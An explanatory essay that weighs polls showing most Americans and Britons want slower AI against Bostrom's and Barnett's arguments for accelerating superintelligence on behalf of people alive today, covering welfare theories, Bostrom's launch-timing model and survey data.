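# Public wishes for slower AI and the case for speeding it up for people alive today

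## What does it mean to set public wishes against the case for faster AI?

The present-people case for acceleration is that advanced AI should come sooner because people alive today would gain more from it, in expected length and quality of life, than they would risk. "Advanced AI" here means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Such systems might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, but they might also kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs these prospects in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

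Many of the people who stand to benefit from faster AI want it to develop more slowly. In the United States, 64% of adults think AI is developing "too fast", according to a survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, reported by the Los Angeles Times in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). People could want slower AI and still be better off with faster AI. Whether their wish weakens the case for faster AI depends on why we should heed people's wishes.

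### People alive now and people who might live

The argument rests on a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. The British philosopher Derek Parfit tested this view with a thought experiment. Suppose that people could live for a thousand years, but in a way that left them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. On a strict person-affecting view, nothing has gone wrong, because the outcome is worse for nobody. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) thought that view deeply mistaken, given what later generations could have achieved over the next million or billion years.

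He also had a smaller case against it. Clare can conceive now and have a child who will live to forty, or wait two months and have a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. Yet if she doesn't, her child has no complaint, because he would otherwise never have existed and his forty years are well worth having.

The same fact about conception explains why, in practice, only people alive now count under this view. A future person's welfare counts in principle, but any choice with large effects on the future also changes which people come into existence. Typically, then, no future person would exist under both options and be better off under one of them. Bostrom (2003) made this point in a note in *Astronomical Waste* while comparing the person-affecting view with standard utilitarianism, under which the welfare of all possible future people counts in full.

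His paper begins with the possible lives lost by delaying space settlement. The supercluster of galaxies around our own contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could sustain 10<sup>10</sup> people, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup>, and every second before humans settle it forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades, so a delay loses a tiny fraction of the future and extinction loses all of it. Reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, since ten million is one percent of a billion. Bostrom therefore concluded that anyone who counts all possible people should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

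For a person-affecting utilitarian, who counts only existing people, the result depends on how long those people can hope to live. If no one now alive will survive to enjoy the far future, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of them, and there were some six billion of them when Bostrom wrote in 2003. He ranked this with poverty, hunger and disease, as a very large harm that need not override every other. But he thought it overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that the breakthroughs needed for such long survival would come within present lifetimes. Even a small chance of an immensely long life can dominate the expected value, provided that extra years and greater mental powers do not quickly lose their value as they accumulate. Speed then matters a great deal, since people who die of old age before the technology arrives get none of those extra years. The utilitarian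 has to weigh the risk that people die too soon against the risk of a catastrophe, and Bostrom left open how to strike that balance.

Someone who argues from all possible people can discount public wishes by treating the eight billion people now alive as a tiny minority of those with something at stake, and she already favours caution whatever the polls show. Someone who wants faster AI for the sake of people alive today can't discount public wishes this way, because those are the people answering the polls.

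### Theories of welfare

The benefit at issue is welfare, or well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* describes.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so on their theory a wish does not matter in itself. A wish for slower AI matters if frustrating it makes people miserable, or if it indicates what they would enjoy. The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give anyone any experience, such as writing a great novel. Many people would refuse to spend their lives plugged into it because they want to write the novel, not just feel that they have.

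That objection leads some philosophers towards the preference theory of welfare, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that what she wants comes about. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, stresses that on standard versions the thing she wants only has to happen, even if she feels no satisfaction. Stronger desires count for more. On this theory, a wish for slower AI does count directly, because if a person wants AI to slow down and it does, her life goes somewhat better for that reason alone.

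Economists came to this theory gradually. In 1920, A. C. Pigou held that welfare consists of states of mind, and he treated people's desires, measured in money, as indirect evidence of those states. Later economists dropped the states of mind and defined welfare by the desires themselves. In 1977, John Harsanyi held that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate test of what is good for her.

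A preference can rest on a mistake. In Heathwood's example, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. His actual preference is for the pie. His informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them, is probably not to eat it. Many preference theorists count only informed preferences. Heathwood thinks they can keep the simpler theory, which counts actual preferences. On that theory, eating the pie is good for the man in itself but bad for him on balance, because the illness frustrates so many of his other desires. The disagreement matters for AI because an advocate of speed can accept a preference theory and add that people would want AI faster if they knew more.

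Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Critics call these theories elitist, and one reply is that a theory can be both elitist and true. Wishes matter directly only if the list includes autonomy (running one's own life) or the theory is a hybrid in which the listed goods benefit only people who want or enjoy them.

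An extra century in good health would plausibly count as a gain on any of these theories. It would bring more pleasure, give most people more of what they want, and leave more time for friendship and knowledge. The present-people case therefore does not depend on which theory is right. However, the objection that going against people's wishes is in itself bad for them depends on a theory that hedonists reject.

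### A patient who declines an operation

Bostrom's 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease. A patient who waits faces a small daily risk that adds up, while surgery carries a large immediate risk but could give her many more years. Suppose a surgeon thinks the surgery would be good for a patient, but she declines it. Why should he respect her refusal?

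He might think that the patient benefits simply from getting what she wants. This treats wishes as welfare and requires some form of preference theory. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, rejects all such theories, arguing in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012) that satisfying even informed and rational preferences does not constitute well-being. Preference theorists usually count only what people want for its own sake. If the patient declines an operation because she expects to miss a year of work, but recovery takes only a month, refusing serves nothing she wants for its own sake. Her other wishes also count, and she may want to see her grandchildren grow up far more than she wants to avoid an operation.

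The surgeon could also take the patient's refusal as evidence that the operation would be bad for her, since she knows how well she bears pain and what she would do with the extra years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, bioethicists commonly reason that patients are typically the best judges of their own good and care about it far more than doctors do. The surgeon can treat wishes as evidence without adopting any particular theory of welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, likewise defend welfare economics by treating preferences as evidence of welfare.

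Preferences can be misleading evidence of what is good for a person, though. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists Hausman's conditions for relying on them. The person must have true beliefs about the alternatives, judge competently what is good for her, and aim at her own good. The patient may refuse because she believes that half of all such operations kill, when one in fifty does. Because of depression, she may believe that her life is not worth prolonging. Or she may want to spare her family the bill, which is not a mistake but makes her refusal weak evidence of what would be good for her. The same doubts apply to poll answers. Bostrom, in a note to his 2026 paper, grants that stated preferences can differ from people's interests because people hold different beliefs about AI, care about relatives or future generations, misunderstand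 their interests, or give the answer that sounds respectable.

Critics see gaps in this account even when its conditions hold. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable evidence of welfare. Hersch objects that other measures, such as life expectancy or surveys of life satisfaction, can also be evidence, and that Hausman's account gives no reason to trust preferences over them when they disagree. AI may be such a case, because forecasts of much longer lives favor speeding it up while the public wants to slow it down.

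An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent raises the question of why a surgeon should honour a patient's refusal even when he is fairly sure that she is acting against her own medical interests. One answer is that the decision belongs to her. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this view: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Treating wishes as authority means holding that people are entitled to decide on a risk to themselves, whether or not they decide well. Ordinary ignorance does not cancel the entitlement. *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia article on consent in healthcare, draws a comparison with choosing a spouse. Most people do so on faulty or incomplete information, and they keep the right to choose. The entitlement also does not depend on a theory of welfare. A surgeon could be certain that long life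 is good for everyone, wanted or not, and still think it wrong to operate on an unwilling patient.

A patient's authority to decide has limits of a different kind. She loses it if she is delirious, and it covers only risks that are hers to take or refuse, so she can't turn down her neighbour's operation. This second limit matters a great deal for AI, because nobody can launch a superintelligence only for the people who want it. It is as if one decision settled the treatment of a whole ward, so that either the patients who refuse the operation would get it anyway or the patients who want it would go without. There is also a related, democratic reason to heed the majority. As Hersch notes, one may think that an elected government ought to enact the will of the people, whether or not doing so is good for them.

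These reasons have different practical consequences. If public wishes matter because frustrating them reduces welfare, that loss is one more item in Bostrom's kind of calculation, and a gain of several centuries of life could easily outweigh it. If they matter as evidence, they may show that some of his numbers are wrong, such as how much people value additional years. If they matter because the public has authority over the decision, the objection is about who may act on the result, and it doesn't dispute the calculation.

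### "Slower", "pause", "ban" and "regulate"

A pace preference is a wish for AI development to speed up, slow down or continue at its current pace. The AP-NORC pollsters asked about pace alone when they offered the answers "too fast", "about right" and "too slow". A pause stops development completely until a set date or until some condition is met. A ban has no planned end, though it may cover only one kind of system. Regulation sets rules for how companies build, test and sell AI, and many such rules, such as those on chatbots for children, could leave the speed of research unchanged.

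People can combine these wishes, so a single label may not describe their view. Someone may want both strict rules and rapid progress. On many of his assumptions, Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, so he wants a pause but not slower development. A pause and a ban can also be hard to tell apart. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI under a treaty of unlimited duration, yet on Bostrom's reading they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

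Commentators often fail to distinguish between wanting AI development to be slower, more careful, regulated or banned. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between a careful approach to managing risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. A voter could pick the careful approach without wanting any delay, or because she disliked the idea of a race. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, described voters as supporting "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI", as though these were one demand. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* (2023) used a poll on slowing down as the starting point for a programme of rules on AI companies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked directly whether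 the government had done too little to regulate AI, and a person could answer yes whatever their view on speed.

A respondent who says "too fast" has not said which of these measures she would accept, or for how long, and on the present-people case they would cause very different losses. During a year's delay, people would die of causes that advanced AI could have prevented. A permanent ban would deny everyone now alive the whole of the promised gain. A safety rule that leaves the launch date unchanged would not shorten anyone's life through delay. Bostrom worries that campaigns for a pause may end in badly designed regulation, which would slow useful applications without addressing the real risks.

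## How does the case for faster AI on behalf of living people work?

In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom weighs the deaths a delay would cause against the extra safety work it would allow. He sets aside exotic questions, such as whether we live in a simulation. He begins with a very simple choice in which almost any risk looks worth taking, then adds complications one at a time, some of which lead to a much more cautious answer.

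### Now or never

Bostrom imagines that humanity must either launch superintelligence today or give it up for good. He assumes that the average person would have 40 years left to live without it. (World life expectancy at birth is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30.) He also assumes that, with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of them die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Someone who always faced that risk could expect to live another 1,400 years.

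Let *x* be the catastrophe risk, meaning the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Even at a risk of 90%, the average person could expect 140 years, more than three times what she has now.

Nearly all of this comes from the assumed 1,400 years. Bostrom also works out a case in which AI adds only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to reverse. The highest acceptable risk then drops to 33%, or to 67% if life after the launch is twice as good as life now. He considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections too. His assumption that everyone alive would receive the new medicine is less conservative.

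The model also assumes that a launch has only two outcomes, long life or death. A reader who commented on Bostrom's paper objected that an AI aligned only with the powerful might leave everyone else in inescapable servitude. If some outcomes are worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. People could then accept a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

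### Choosing a date

Developers could also wait while safety researchers reduce the risk. To find the best moment, Bostrom uses four quantities:

- *m*<sub>0</sub>, the yearly death rate before launch, which is 1/40 or 2.5%
- *m*<sub>1</sub>, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400 or about 0.07%
- *p*, the catastrophe risk if the launch happens now
- *r*, the rate at which safety work lowers that risk

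Waiting a little longer has a cost, because some people die who might otherwise have lived to enjoy the long life. That cost is *m*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − *p*), since they would have had only a 1 − *p* chance of surviving the launch. The main benefit is *r* × *p*, the reduction in risk. There is also a small benefit from the time spent waiting, which people get to live through whatever happens later. A year of it is worth 1/1,400 of the long life, or *m*<sub>1</sub>. The best moment to launch comes when the cost equals the benefits, and rearranging gives

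*p* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

While the risk is above this threshold, it is better to wait. Once the risk reaches it, further waiting costs more than it gains.

Suppose safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, so a risk of 20% becomes 18% after one year. The formula uses a continuous rate, which makes *r* about 0.105, and the threshold comes to about 19%. A starting risk of 20% therefore justifies waiting about eight months, and a starting risk of 50% justifies waiting a little over nine years. If the risk starts at 5%, people should launch at once. In this example, people who wait until the best moment still launch with nearly a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

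Faster safety work can lengthen or shorten the wait. If researchers halve the risk every year, the threshold falls to about 3%, but a starting risk of 20% reaches it in two and a half years. If they cut the risk by only 1% a year, the threshold rises to about 69%, because people would die waiting for very little extra safety. Long waits make sense when the risk starts high and falls slowly, but still fast enough to justify waiting.

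The length of the wait also depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom applies an annual rate of 2.5% to people of all ages, but deaths cluster in old age, so fewer people would die during a short delay than his model implies. He puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of eight billion people. With that rate in the same formula, the threshold in the example falls from 19% to about 6%. A starting risk of 20% would take about eleven years to fall that far, or somewhat less once we allow for the ageing of people now alive, so the formula no longer supports a wait of only eight months.

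### The preferences already in the model

So far, a life of 1,400 years counts as 35 times as good as a life of 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value years this way, so he adds assumptions about their preferences.

He begins with time discounting, which means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years lived today, and the expected 40 are worth about 18. He then supposes that life after the launch is twice as good as life now, which raises the 33 years to 65.

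Finally, Bostrom allows for risk aversion over life-years. A risk-averse person values each added year less the more years she already expects, so she refuses some gambles that would raise her expected lifespan. Bostrom gives *L* years a value proportional to *L*<sup>1−γ</sup>, where γ (gamma) measures the aversion. When γ is zero, a person cares only about her expected years. He uses 0.26, a typical value from health economics, where most estimates fall between 0.15 and 0.35. A person with that value would refuse a coin flip between doubling her remaining life and dying immediately, and would accept the gamble only if her chance of winning were at least 60%.

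The table adds these assumptions one at a time. The waiting times are Bostrom's and use his death rate of 2.5%. The first risk limit is also his, and the other limits follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years only | 97% | 8 months |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years |
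| Discounting, and life twice as good | 72% | none |
| Discounting, life twice as good, and risk aversion of 0.26 | 61% | 1.1 years |

Discounting alone more than halves the acceptable risk, even with the technology and its dangers unchanged. An advocate of this argument therefore can't treat people's preferences as irrelevant, because the acceptable risk depends on them. The argument uses people's preferences about the length and quality of their lives, but not about what happens with AI.

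### What a refusal would imply

We can also run the model backwards, from a person's choice to her preferences. Suppose someone turns down a launch with a 10% risk of killing everyone, although the only alternative is never to launch. If she believes the forecast of 1,400 years and thinks only about her own lifespan, she refuses when

0.9 × 1,400<sup>1−γ</sup> < 40<sup>1−γ</sup>,

which requires a γ of about 0.97 or more. At that level, the extra 1,360 years add only about a ninth to the value of the first 40. Someone at 0.26 would value the long life about fourteen times as highly as the short one.

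In his appendix, Bostrom applies risk aversion to years he has already discounted and adjusted for quality. On that version she needs a γ of about 0.92, still far above anything he cites from health economics. Someone could dismiss her refusal by saying that hardly anyone has such preferences, so she must have misunderstood the offer.

But she may doubt that the long life will reach her. The treatments might fail, or only the rich might get them. If she cares only about expected years and thinks she will otherwise live her usual 40, she should refuse the 10% risk only if she puts her chance of the long life below about 0.3%, which would be extreme scepticism. With Bostrom's discounting, doubled quality of life and risk aversion of 0.26, however, the figure rises to about 7%. If she expects a longer life but not a better one, it rises to about 21%. A person with quite ordinary preferences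 could therefore refuse the gamble because she expects no improvement in her quality of life and gives the medicine, say, a one in ten chance of reaching her. So we can't tell from her refusal alone whether she objects to the risk or doubts that she would get the long life.

### Why wanting AI slower is not a refusal

Someone who wants slower AI may still want the long life that superintelligence could bring, and may think a later launch gives her a better chance of it. Waiting is often the best choice in Bostrom's model too.

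Bostrom's more detailed version separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between its arrival and its full deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months, then 25% for the following year, and much more slowly after that, so the early part of a pause reduces the risk most.

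In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk of launching it falls by 5% a year until then. He finds that the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and a little over two years if it would carry an 80% risk. He also considers safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, so developers can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. If developers start out unsure how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average pause in this scenario from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

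The same model implies that people should not slow down before AGI exists. If they could also shorten the five years until AGI, the best plan at a 20% risk would be to launch 1.3 years from now. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Someone who wants slower AI might therefore disagree with him about research today but agree that companies should hold back a finished system until they have tested it.

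Better medicine developed without AGI would also change the timing. If people expected it to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch AGI as late as 50 years from now, since most of them would still be alive. His argument for urgency thus depends partly on assuming that nothing else will greatly extend life in the meantime.

Bostrom denies that his analysis implies any particular policy. Nobody can choose a launch date, and attempts to slow AI could backfire. A pause might push development towards less scrupulous companies or into secret military projects. Chips could pile up during the pause, causing a sudden and more dangerous jump when it ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

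### Matthew Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, wants AI to develop faster. He expects it to bring billions of living people better medicine, greater prosperity and a wider range of products. He focuses on those people mainly because nobody can reliably predict a policy's effects over millions of years. He points out that experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, and that nobody would accept a devastating war now because of its supposed benefits in a billion years.

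Barnett also disputes that human extinction from AI would be an astronomical loss of the kind that Bostrom described in 2003. AI systems that killed everyone would probably survive and might build a civilisation that spread through space, whereas an asteroid might leave the Earth without intelligent life. Barnett would still regard extinction from AI as a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but he thinks we should weigh their deaths against the lives that AI could save. In his view, a system capable enough to destroy humanity would also be capable enough to transform medicine. Readers who doubt that an AI civilisation would have moral value, or who care about the survival of humanity itself, will reject this argument.

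Barnett would accept some delays. He thinks it would clearly be worth waiting one year to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not worth waiting ten years to lower it by one point. He estimates that about 68 million people would die in each year of the longer delay, or 680 million in total. That is about 8.3% of the people now alive, while the one-point cut in extinction risk would save only an expected 1%. His comparison assumes that advanced AI could prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. If new treatments took years to test and distribute, or failed to prevent some deaths, fewer people would die because of the delay.

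Barnett also doubts that waiting would make AI much safer. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. In Bostrom's terms, he thinks *r* would be close to zero during a pause. Bostrom expects *r* to be high during a pause once AGI exists, because researchers could study the system itself. Barnett's examples support his view when early failures are small enough to learn from, which would not be true of a catastrophe that killed everyone.

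### Haggstrom's criticism

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom for considering only how long and how well people live, which leaves out most of what they care about, such as future generations. Jan Kulveit made a similar point in a comment on Bostrom's paper, adding that people want the world not to end and to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives. He thinks it might roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one to save their parents and grandparents. In his reply to Kulveit, he agreed that people have the other preferences too. He said a wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, and that AI might help people understand the world better.

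Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. Another reader of Bostrom's paper used the example in which the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who cares only about her own lifespan would wait eight months and expect to live 1,120 years. If she gave up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, she could wait eleven years and still expect to live about 1,008. The longer wait would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

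Haggstrom anticipates the reply that people are confused and would agree with Bostrom if they thought clearly. He calls this a kind of paternalism. He doesn't always object to paternalism, but he does when it exposes everyone to a 95% chance of death in exchange for a longer life. That figure is extreme. In Bostrom's model, launching is worthwhile at a 95% risk of death if the choice is now or never and only expected years of life count. Once he adds discounting, better lives and risk aversion, the highest acceptable risk is about 61%, which would hardly reassure Haggstrom.

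He also calls Bostrom's restriction to people alive today a "deniability clause", complaining that it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown it as merely what follows from one moral view. Bostrom told his critics that he does not endorse that view as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth working out what each part of a more complicated ethics implies. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but Bostrom also states some of his conclusions without the qualification, as when he calls risky surgery the appropriate analogy for superintelligence.

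Haggstrom's last complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and he doubts they would give it. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would think it absurd to be asked. He cites no survey to support that guess.

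## What do people say about the pace of AI?

Haggstrom's guess is about one gamble, a small risk of dying soon in return for the prospect of a very long life. Most pollsters have simply asked whether AI is moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. In American and British polls since December 2025, between half and about seven in ten people answered "too fast", and at most 8% answered "too slow".

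### Too fast, about right or too slow

The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 American adults from a nationally representative panel between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought development was too fast. About half of adults thought the government should give high priority to promoting innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times, while about eight in ten wanted the same priority for keeping AI under human control.

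Americans had given similar answers seven months earlier, which suggests that people weren't simply repeating the news. By the later date, the leaders of some AI companies were also calling for a slowdown. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. Of these, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*).

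YouGov, which polls Americans for The Economist, found that 71% thought AI was advancing too quickly in early May 2026 and 65% thought so three weeks later. The two questions differed slightly, so the lower figure probably doesn't mean that people changed their minds. In the later poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC later found a gap of 22 points between the parties, compared with YouGov's 5. Republicans may have moved over the summer towards President Trump's opposition to a slowdown, but the pollsters also used different panels and questions, which could explain much of the difference.

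Fox News polled 1,005 registered voters in January about the use of AI in the United States. About six in ten thought it was moving too quickly, three in ten thought the pace was right, and 6% thought it was too slow.

The lowest figure comes from a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of them thought AI was moving too fast. The organisation that commissioned the poll had little reason to want a low figure, since it was launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry opposed during his failed run for Congress. The voters also ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. The ranking matters on the preference theory of welfare, which gives stronger desires more weight. But it is weak evidence of how strongly voters feel, since someone can care a great deal about AI and still care more about the other twelve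 issues.

British adults gave much the same answers as Americans. In a December 2025 survey reported in *UK Compass*, 65% thought AI was developing too fast and 2% thought it was moving too slowly. The firms Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights ran the survey, and YouGov collected the data.

| Poll | Date and sample | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 US adults | How fast AI technology in the US is developing | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
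| Poll for Bores's group, in Gold | September 2026, 1,502 US registered voters | How fast AI is moving | 50% too fast |
| YouGov for The Economist | 29 May–1 June 2026, US adults | How fast AI is advancing | 65% too quickly, 22% about right, 1% too slowly |
| YouGov for The Economist | 9–11 May 2026, US adults | How fast AI is advancing | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 US adults | How fast AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
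| Fox News | 23–26 January 2026, 1,005 US registered voters | How fast the use of AI in the US is moving | About 60% too quickly, about 30% right, 6% too slowly |
| *UK Compass* | December 2025, 2,774 UK adults | How fast AI is developing | 65% too fast, 2% too slow |

Some polls about the pace of AI measure people's expectations rather than their preferences. In March 2026, for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 American adults whether AI development was "moving faster than you expected". 51% said it was, 38% said it was moving about as fast as they had expected, and 8% said it was slower. Someone who wanted rapid progress would also answer "faster" if it exceeded their expectations.

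### Speed or caution

Other pollsters have made people choose between speed and caution, giving a reason for one or both. Fox News did so in the poll that Balara reported. Axios' *Americans to business* reports a 2025 Harris poll in which people chose between getting AI right the first time and getting breakthroughs sooner. Public Citizen, which wants tighter rules on AI, lists several more American polls that support its position. *UK Compass* also cites a British poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI.

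| Poll | The cautious answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, UK, late 2025, in *UK Compass* | Safety should take priority over speed, even if that slows development | 89% |
| Fox News, 1,001 US registered voters, 12–15 December 2025, in Balara | A careful approach to manage risks, over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, US adults, September 2025, in Public Citizen | The government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
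| Axios and Harris, US, 2025, in Axios | Companies should create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs | 77% |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, US voters, July 2024, in Public Citizen | A careful, controlled approach, over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% |

The polls' sponsors had different goals. The Special Competitive Studies Project, for example, aims to keep the United States ahead in technologies such as AI, yet four-fifths of the people it surveyed accepted slower development for the sake of safety. The sponsors' politics therefore can't easily explain these majorities.

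The majorities who choose caution over speed are larger than the majorities who think AI is moving too fast. One reason is that people who are content with the present pace have to pick a side, and most of them pick caution. But some pick speed. About a fifth of voters in the Fox News poll and 23% of people in the Harris poll chose speed, far more than the few per cent who say AI is moving too slowly. The wording of the questions may also make caution sound like common sense.

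Only the Harris question comes close to the choice that Bostrom and Barnett describe, because it mentions breakthroughs that people would have to wait for. But it leaves out what those breakthroughs might be and that some people could die waiting for them. So although a large majority chose caution, we don't know how many would still choose it if they expected people to die because of the delay.

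People are less pessimistic about AI in medicine than about AI in general. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in health care, and 43% expected more good than harm. The figures were 64% and 27% for education, and 55% and 34% for their own daily lives. In the British survey, health care was one of only five areas, out of eighteen, where people felt more positive than negative about AI. Since 65% of the same Britons thought AI was developing too fast, many of them must also feel positive about AI in health care. They may already know that AI could help doctors and still want it to develop more slowly.

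### Advanced AI

Most of these questions were about "AI" in general, while the case for speeding up AI for people alive today concerns systems far more capable than today's chatbots. The Future of Life Institute, a group that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, asked Americans about such systems in October 2025. Public Citizen reports that only 5% wanted AI to develop "as quickly as possible", and 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe.

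The survey also covered "expert-level AI". 40% of respondents wanted developers to halt until they could show that it was safe and controllable, and another 17% thought nobody should ever build it. Most objectors therefore wanted a conditional delay. On the present-people case, people alive today would lose much less from such a delay than from a permanent ban, provided that developers could eventually meet the condition. If no one can prove such a system safe, as an advocate of speed could argue, the conditional halt would become permanent too. The question didn't cover what standard of proof people had in mind, or how long they would wait for it.

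Many people think the danger is serious. YouGov found in December 2025 that 75% of British adults were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. In an October 2026 ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 people, 33% of American adults saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. But when YouGov asked Americans in late May whether they agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. These results are compatible, because people can be concerned about a threat without expecting it to kill everyone. In the same YouGov poll, 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, so at least about two-thirds of that group did not agree that superintelligence would kill everyone.

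### Who gains, in British eyes

Britons have told pollsters more about the benefits they expect from AI than about how fast they want it to develop. In the *UK Compass* survey, 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and 10% thought it would benefit the working or middle class. Participants in the accompanying focus groups repeatedly raised this belief unprompted. Asked who would benefit, one participant, Mira, answered, "Not us. Just the billionaires."

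This matters to the argument for faster AI because a person with ordinary preferences could refuse Bostrom's gamble if she doubted that the new medicine would reach her. Most Britons seem to have that kind of doubt about the gains from AI, although the question was about economic benefits, not longer lives. Similarly, in a June 2026 survey by the ONS, Britain's national statistics office, fewer than half of men (41%) and women (31%) agreed that AI would benefit them.

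The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research, have commissioned a more detailed survey. In *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, NatCen, a social research organisation, describes the round it carried out in November 2024 with a randomly recruited panel. The round covered people's experience of AI, their views of particular uses in policing, health care and finance, and how they thought the government should regulate it. It therefore provides evidence about trust and regulation, but little about whether Britons want AI sooner or later.

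*UK Compass* combines that survey with others to argue that British demand for control has climbed steadily. The two institutes found that support for regulation rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024–25. *UK Compass* also cites its own finding that 85% want stronger laws to make AI safe, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that 89% support putting safety before speed. The rise from 62% to 72% is good evidence of a change because both figures come from the same series of surveys. The 85% and 89% come from different questions, which people might have answered the same way in 2023.

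### China and the rest of the world

The polls on the pace of AI in the first table all come from the United States and the United Kingdom, which together hold about 5% of the world's people. These polls don't show what people think in other countries, including China and India, which together hold more than a third of the world's people. If two-thirds of all Americans and Britons wanted slower AI, they would make up about 3% of everyone alive.

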